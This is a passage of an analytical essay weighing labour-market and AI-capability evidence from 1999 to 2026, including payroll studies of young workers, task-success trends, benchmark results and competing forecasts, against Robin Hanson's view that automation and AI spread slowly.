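For the lowest-paid occupations, those with average pay below 1.5 times the minimum wage, β two years after an increase was −0.08 in 1999–2009 and −0.22 in 2010–2018. This means a 10% rise in the minimum wage reduced employment in an occupation one standard deviation more routine than average by about 0.8% in the earlier period and about 2.2% in the later one, relative to an average occupation. Better-paid occupations showed no such effect after the crisis.

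The acceleration is less certain than it looks from those two numbers. Their standard errors are 0.04 and 0.06, so the gap between them is about twice its own standard error, near the usual threshold for significance. Allowing for trends that began before the wage increases changed the estimates to −0.12 and −0.22 and raised the standard error of the later one to 0.14, which puts the gap well within the noise. However, a separate household survey also showed the effect growing over time.

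Aaronson and Phelan attributed the acceleration to higher minimum wages and cheaper sales terminals, such as self-scanners and ordering kiosks, and found somewhat more support for the wage explanation. The effect of minimum wages had grown for routine manual jobs, but had been steady since 1999 for jobs heavy in routine cognitive tasks, where one might look first for signs of AI. So automation can depart from its trend because a law changes or a familiar machine gets cheaper, and someone watching for precursors of an AI revolution could easily mistake such a departure for one.

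Most of the conflict with Scholl and Hanson comes from using different measures. O\*NET's automation ratings are based on answers from people who still have the job, so a cashier replaced by a kiosk drops out of the survey. Aaronson and Phelan counted the lost jobs. They also studied a group that made up about 18% of employment, while Scholl and Hanson looked for patterns across all 832 job types. β measures how strongly employers react to a given wage increase, not total automation. A stronger reaction in low-wage jobs is compatible with a flat national average.

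Scholl and Hanson found that changes in automation did not predict changes in employment, but Aaronson and Phelan's work suggests one reason they might have missed an effect. In a summary for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Aaronson and Phelan reported that minimum wage increases had no detectable overall effect on low-wage employment, because jobs that involve dealing with people grew as routine jobs shrank.

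Even that balance hid large differences between racial groups. In their later analysis of 2010–2018, a 10% rise in the minimum wage reduced low-wage employment among non-Asian people of color by about 6.4% after two years, but had almost no effect among white and Asian American workers. A study of occupational averages cannot show losses concentrated in particular groups.

### The wider workforce

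Freeman and colleagues worked from the same O\*NET questionnaires as Scholl and Hanson, so their results are not independent confirmation, but they asked a different question. They wanted to know whether work changes mainly because people move between occupations or because the occupations themselves change. They combined worker surveys from 2003–2008 and from 2013–2018, adjusted them to represent 2005 and 2015, and split the change in each job feature into parts:

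ΔA = Σ W₀ΔA + Σ A₀ΔW + Σ ΔAΔW.

Here A₀ is the level of a feature in an occupation in 2005, W₀ is that occupation's share of employment that year, and Δ is the change by 2015. The first term on the right is change within occupations, the second is movement between them, and the third is the interaction of the two. Change within occupations was larger than movement between them for 222 of the 244 survey questions.

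Movement between occupations mattered so little partly because the features that supposedly put jobs at risk hardly predicted which occupations would shrink. An occupation's level of automation in 2005 accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how its share of employment changed over the next ten years, and no single feature accounted for more than 4%. These results support Scholl and Hanson's finding that automation and employment were only weakly related, and count against forecasts that start from a list of vulnerable occupations.

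But if most change happens inside jobs, occupational data is a poorer place to look for early signs of AI. A new technology could alter what millions of people do all day while the list of occupations and the number of people in each stayed much the same. Freeman and colleagues cite a count of software categories per occupation, which rose from 12.5 in 2015 to 15.8 in 2018, with 90% of the increase inside occupations. They found the pace of change generally modest and thought it would leave ample time to adjust if it continued.

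In 2022 the Bureau of Labor Statistics published an article in its *Monthly Labor Review* that tested warnings about job losses from robots and AI. It covered 27 occupations that widely cited books and papers had named as threatened, and compared their growth before and after the AI advances of the early 2010s. Earlier computing had probably had little effect on ten of them. The other 17, which include cashiers, telemarketers and computer programmers, had probably been losing work to older technology as well.

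| Occupations | Growth 1999–2009 | Growth 2008–2018 | Projected growth 2019–2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 exposed mainly to AI and robots | 10.4% | 13.9% | 5.8% |
| 17 also exposed to older computing | 7.1% | 2.7% | −1.8% |
| All US jobs | 10.5% | 6.6% | 3.7% |

The ten occupations closest to a pure test of AI grew twice as fast as overall employment after 2008. The number of interpreters and translators increased by 49% during a decade of rapid progress in machine translation, and the number of heavy truck drivers by 9%. The Bureau found little support for a general acceleration of job loss or a break with earlier trends, which agrees with Scholl and Hanson. It used job counts instead of workers' opinions, so rating drift can't explain the result.

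Job counts can miss automation, because an occupation can grow while machines take over much of its work if demand rises fast enough. The article also used a rather high threshold for alarm. It treated Frey and Osborne's 47% as a forecast that employment would fall by that much in twenty years, though they had expressly declined to make such a forecast, and then observed that few occupations had ever declined that fast.

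Some occupations shrank sharply, which can't be seen in the totals. The number of telemarketers fell by 37% in 1999–2009 and by 51% in 2008–2018. Over the same periods, the number of journalists fell by 20% and 28%, and the number of computer programmers by 30% and 41%. Changes in occupational definitions and in the data series may explain part of these declines, and offshoring and ordinary software are likelier causes than AI. Even when the Bureau's forecast for the total was accurate, its forecast for a particular job could be far off. It projected that the 27 occupations together would grow by 7.8% in 2008–2018, and they grew by 7.5%, but it projected a fall of only 3% for programmers, compared with the actual 41%.

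## Jobs, AI capability and Hanson's forecast since ChatGPT, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, almost three years after Scholl and Hanson finished their working paper. On 5 May 2025 Hanson added a sentence to *No Recent Automation Revolution* to report that, according to Scholl, five more years of data had not changed the results much. He gave no figures and did not say which results had changed a little.

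Even taken at face value, the update covers little of the period since ChatGPT's release. Five more years of data would extend the series to about 2024. At O\*NET's usual pace, that would add about 500 ratings to the original 1,505, and only about 200 of them could date from after the release. The update is some evidence against an automation revolution in the early 2020s, but almost none about the effects of ChatGPT and its successors.

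### A forecast of decades

In 2025 Hanson also made a forecast about AI, which his 2019 post had not done. In the title of his essay, *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, GPT stands for "general purpose technology", one with uses across the whole economy, rather than the type of language model in "ChatGPT". Hanson argued that steam, electricity and personal computers took decades to have a wide impact because firms had to reorganise their work and invest in whatever else the new technology needed. He expected AI to take decades too before its impact was large enough to show up in GDP growth or workforce participation, though he acknowledged that millions of people were already paying about $10 a month for language models.

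He also appealed to past booms, writing that share prices and enthusiasm for automation have risen and crashed together in four cycles since 1900, with the stock booms ending around 1929, 1973, 2000 and "soon". This argument is weaker than the one about reorganising work because it relies on only three completed cycles and leaves out the crash of 2007 to 2009, which was the worst since the 1930s and did not follow a boom in automation.

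Hanson quoted Andrew McAfee, who studies technology and business at MIT and disagrees with him. McAfee expects generative AI to have an effect sooner than steam or electricity did, because it spreads over the internet and people can use it in ordinary language. Hanson replied that creating economic value with AI takes far more than that, and that many who had tried it found it hard. McAfee's reasons explain why individuals took up chatbots so quickly, but they are much less useful for explaining how a hospital or an insurance company would rebuild its procedures around AI, which Hanson considers the slow part.

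One reader of the essay raised a more serious difficulty, that AI might eventually do some of the reorganising itself, though the reader thought this was a long way off. If it is close, earlier technologies such as the steam engine are a poor guide, because they could not redesign the factories that used them.

Hanson advised people without special expertise to prepare in ways that do not depend on the details, such as insuring against many workers losing their jobs at once. He also suggested tracking GDP growth, workforce participation and the factors that predict automation, in case AI turned out to have huge effects.

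### The national statistics

U.S. workforce participation had barely changed by late 2026. The share of adults who had a job or were looking for one was 61.8% in November, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), compared with just over 62% when ChatGPT came out. An ageing population could explain a fall of that size.

Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, and the Labor Department lowered its earlier counts for September and October by 78,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). But unemployment fell to 4%. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that the economy had added an average of 47,000 jobs a month over the last three months, which was enough to keep unemployment from rising because there was almost no net immigration. Slow job growth alone is therefore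 not a sign that machines are replacing people.

Productivity, or output per hour worked, is better evidence than the number of jobs, because it should rise if machines take over work even when the number of jobs stays the same. It also contributes directly to GDP growth, which is roughly productivity growth plus growth in hours worked. The 3.6% in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) is one quarter's growth expressed as an annual rate, so it doesn't by itself show an acceleration. Over the year to that quarter, productivity rose 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, so the other three quarters must have averaged an annual rate of about 1.6%. The preliminary figure for the year to the end of 2025, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), was higher, at 2.8%. Growth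 of 2.1% is close to the average since the Second World War.

These figures agree with Hanson's forecast, but they are a weak test of it. The forecast covers decades, and less than two years of that period had passed. Many people who expect AI to transform the economy would not have expected to see the effect in GDP by 2026.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The clearest candidate for a precursor trend comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that appear in the records continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. They used existing ratings of O\*NET tasks to rank occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with. They then divided the occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed, and tracked employment in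 each group by age.

They found no widespread job loss. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). In the data to July 2025, this shortfall was 15%. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

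The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. O\*NET's automation ratings come from people in work, so a change like this would hardly show up in them.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and their own checks give reasons for doubt. In a longer-running sample of firms, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changed the gap (17.8 points). Adjusting for each occupation's share of college graduates reduced it to 9.1 points. Adding interest rates and remote work to that adjustment reduced it to 8.0 points, with a standard error of 5.7, which is not clearly different from zero.

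The education result is hard to interpret. Jobs exposed to AI tend to be graduate jobs, so a general slump in demand for graduates could produce the same gap without AI. But if AI is best at what people learn from textbooks, it would harm new graduates in particular, and adjusting for education would remove part of a real effect of AI.

### When the hiring slump began

Iscenko and Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, blame interest rates instead. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI, so they have a stake in the answer, but their main evidence is easy to check. In a database of 238 million American job advertisements, vacancies in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT was released. The Federal Reserve began its steepest series of rate rises in forty years in March 2022. They also note that almost half of the fall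 in young workers' employment in software engineering and customer service, two occupations often used as examples, had happened by June 2023, and few large companies could have reorganised their staffing around a new chatbot in six months.

They also point out that an ordinary hiring freeze can make it look as if entry-level jobs in particular are being cut. If an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 stops hiring for a year and dismisses nobody, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, because everyone gets a year older and no new 22-year-olds arrive. Older groups stay the same size because younger workers age into them.

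Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) also found, in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations rose from early 2022, before ChatGPT's release. After the release, graduates whose courses were more closely related to what AI can do had better-paid first jobs and shorter job searches, the opposite of what we would expect if AI were simply replacing workers. At the New York Fed, Audoly, Guerin and Topa (2026), in *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor Market Effects of AI?*, found little sign of a separate fall in demand due to AI. In their data, the gap in job advertisements opened before 2022 and stopped growing after 2023.

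Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the employment gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. This evidence is weaker than it looks. If firms cut entry-level hiring in 2022 or 2023 and kept it at the lower level, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 would keep falling for about four years, until everyone hired at the old rate had passed 25. A gap still growing in 2028 would be much harder to explain this way.

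Better evidence for an AI effect comes from how people use AI in each occupation. Anthropic publishes data on whether users of its Claude models hand over whole tasks or work on them with the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment among the youngest workers fell by about 10 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in handing over tasks, while collaborative use showed no such decline. Interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern. Researchers at the Dallas Fed also found that demand for workers was still falling at Texas firms more exposed to AI, which had reduced their job advertisements by 5 to 6% by mid-2024 and by 8 to 9% by early 2026.

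A Census Bureau study, *You're (not) Hired*, attributes at most a quarter of young workers' relative decline up to mid-2025 to interest-rate shocks. It also finds that their hiring dropped abruptly when ChatGPT was released. The timing fits an AI explanation, but the drop seems too sudden for one, for the reason Iscenko and Millet give. Other causes probably explain most of the decline up to 2023, though AI is a plausible reason why entry-level hiring has not recovered.

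Even if AI caused the whole gap, it would be small compared with some forecasts. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The gap still matters for Hanson's argument because he expects large changes to start as small, measurable ones. The Stanford group announced in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that it would update its main results every month, which is close to the tracking system Hanson asked for in 2019.

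### A rising tide

Payrolls show what employers have done with AI so far. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, measured what it can do, and whether it improves gradually or in jumps. They collected 12,078 realistic examples of 6,648 O\*NET tasks that involve text, and had five language models, from a pool of 41, attempt each one. People with experience of the work then scored the answers from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without changes. Mertens and colleagues modelled the chance of acceptance as

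P = 1/(1 + e^(−(α + β log₁₀T))),

where T is the time the task takes a person and β shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is steep, models succeed at nearly everything below a certain length and fail at nearly everything above it, so a slightly better model can suddenly do a whole class of longer tasks. They call this a crashing wave. If β is shallow, each new model improves a little on tasks of every length, like a rising tide.

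Mertens and colleagues found that success falls slowly as tasks get longer, with a slope of −0.27. If a model succeeds at 60% of tasks of one length, it will succeed at about 53% of tasks ten times as long. If the slope were ten times as steep, it would succeed at only 9% of the longer tasks. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% to 70%. Mertens and colleagues project that if the trend continues, success will reach 88 to 97% by 2030, depending on the length of the task. They regard this as an upper bound, because progress may slow.

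This supports Hanson's view that AI does not advance in a few great leaps. But it undermines his argument against Martin Ford that jobs require such different levels of machine ability that steady progress automates only a few at a time. Very different tasks in the sample get similar scores and improve together, so gradual progress in ability could still lead to sudden automation. If employers hand over a task only when AI succeeds at least 85% of the time, they would hand over very little at today's 70% but could hand over almost everything in the sample at the projected 2030 level.

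Whether progress was "gradual" also depends on the measure. On such a flat curve, a small gain in success rate is equivalent to a large gain in task length. Measured by task length, the models were improving very fast, with the length of task they could do at a given success rate doubling every 2.7 months.

The study covers only text, and a job is more than a list of separate tasks. Mertens told MIT Sloan that many jobs include some work that language models can't do, so people and AI will probably divide the work differently instead of whole occupations disappearing. The trend data stop in the third quarter of 2025, so they include none of the leading models of late 2026.

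### Hanson's timeline and the mathematics results

Hanson's 2019 timeline of at least a century rested on researchers' reports that their subfields had covered only 5 to 10% of the distance to human ability in twenty years. AI has since progressed much faster than that in mathematics. In July 2025, the research group Epoch AI introduced Tier 4, the hardest part of its FrontierMath set of very difficult problems, and the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no earlier AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

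At the pace Hanson's researchers described, fourteen months would cover about half a percent of the distance to human ability. A benchmark score does not measure that distance, and FrontierMath problems have definite answers, unlike most paid work. Hanson thinks of intelligence as a large collection of tools, so he could say that mathematical ability is only one of them. But GPT-6 Astra is a general model, not a program built for mathematics. Anyone defending a timeline of centuries would now have to name other human abilities that are centuries away and explain why the methods that worked so quickly on these problems will not work on them.

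The two scores are better evidence about how far AI still has to go than about lumpiness, because they don't show whether models improved steadily in between. They also do little to weaken Hanson's economic argument. In the 2025 essay he admitted that he was not following the technical details as closely as he had in the 1980s boom, but said he didn't need them to see the big picture. That is reasonable for a claim about how slowly firms reorganise, but not for his timeline, which he had based on researchers' reports of technical progress.

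### Two forecasts from November 2026

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario "AI 2027", published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All its authors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow things down. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Previously, the author with the shortest timeline had given only a 50% chance of AI replacing the best researchers before 2029. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

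Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* on the same day. They agree that AI is transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think slow adaptation by people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

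Their position keeps Hanson's argument about general purpose technologies but drops his long timeline, and it fits the record of 2022 to 2026 better than either Hanson's full view or a forecast of immediate upheaval. In those years AI became far better at mathematics while productivity grew at an ordinary rate. The AI Futures Project expects the decisive change to begin inside AI laboratories, where the slowness of ordinary firms matters much less. The two groups disagree most about whether AI research is more like a FrontierMath problem, which a computer can check, or more like running a business. If it is more like a FrontierMath problem, AI could improve itself a great deal before most offices had changed, and Hanson's three signs would give little warning.

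The AI Futures forecast has the advantage that it can be tested soon. AI Futures thought AI would probably be able to replace the best researchers by the end of 2027. Hanson's forecast of "decades" and the slow adaptation that Kapoor and his co-authors expect will take much longer to test.

### The fall in AI shares

Hanson predicted that the stock boom would end "soon" but gave no date or size for the fall. On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below its October record, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Chip makers did worse, with an index of their shares losing a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). After another drop on 4 December the Nasdaq stood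 at 24,187, a little below its level a month earlier.

This might be the start of the bust that Hanson expected, but it is far smaller than the ones he compared it to. The Nasdaq lost more than three-quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002. Hanson's prediction was also about the S&P 500, which covers a wider range of companies and should fall less if only AI shares drop.

Even a full crash in AI share prices would not show that AI will take decades to change the economy. Share prices depend on how useful the technology is, but also on who will make the profits and how much the data centres cost. Dot-com investors lost money, but the internet later had the big effects they had hoped for.
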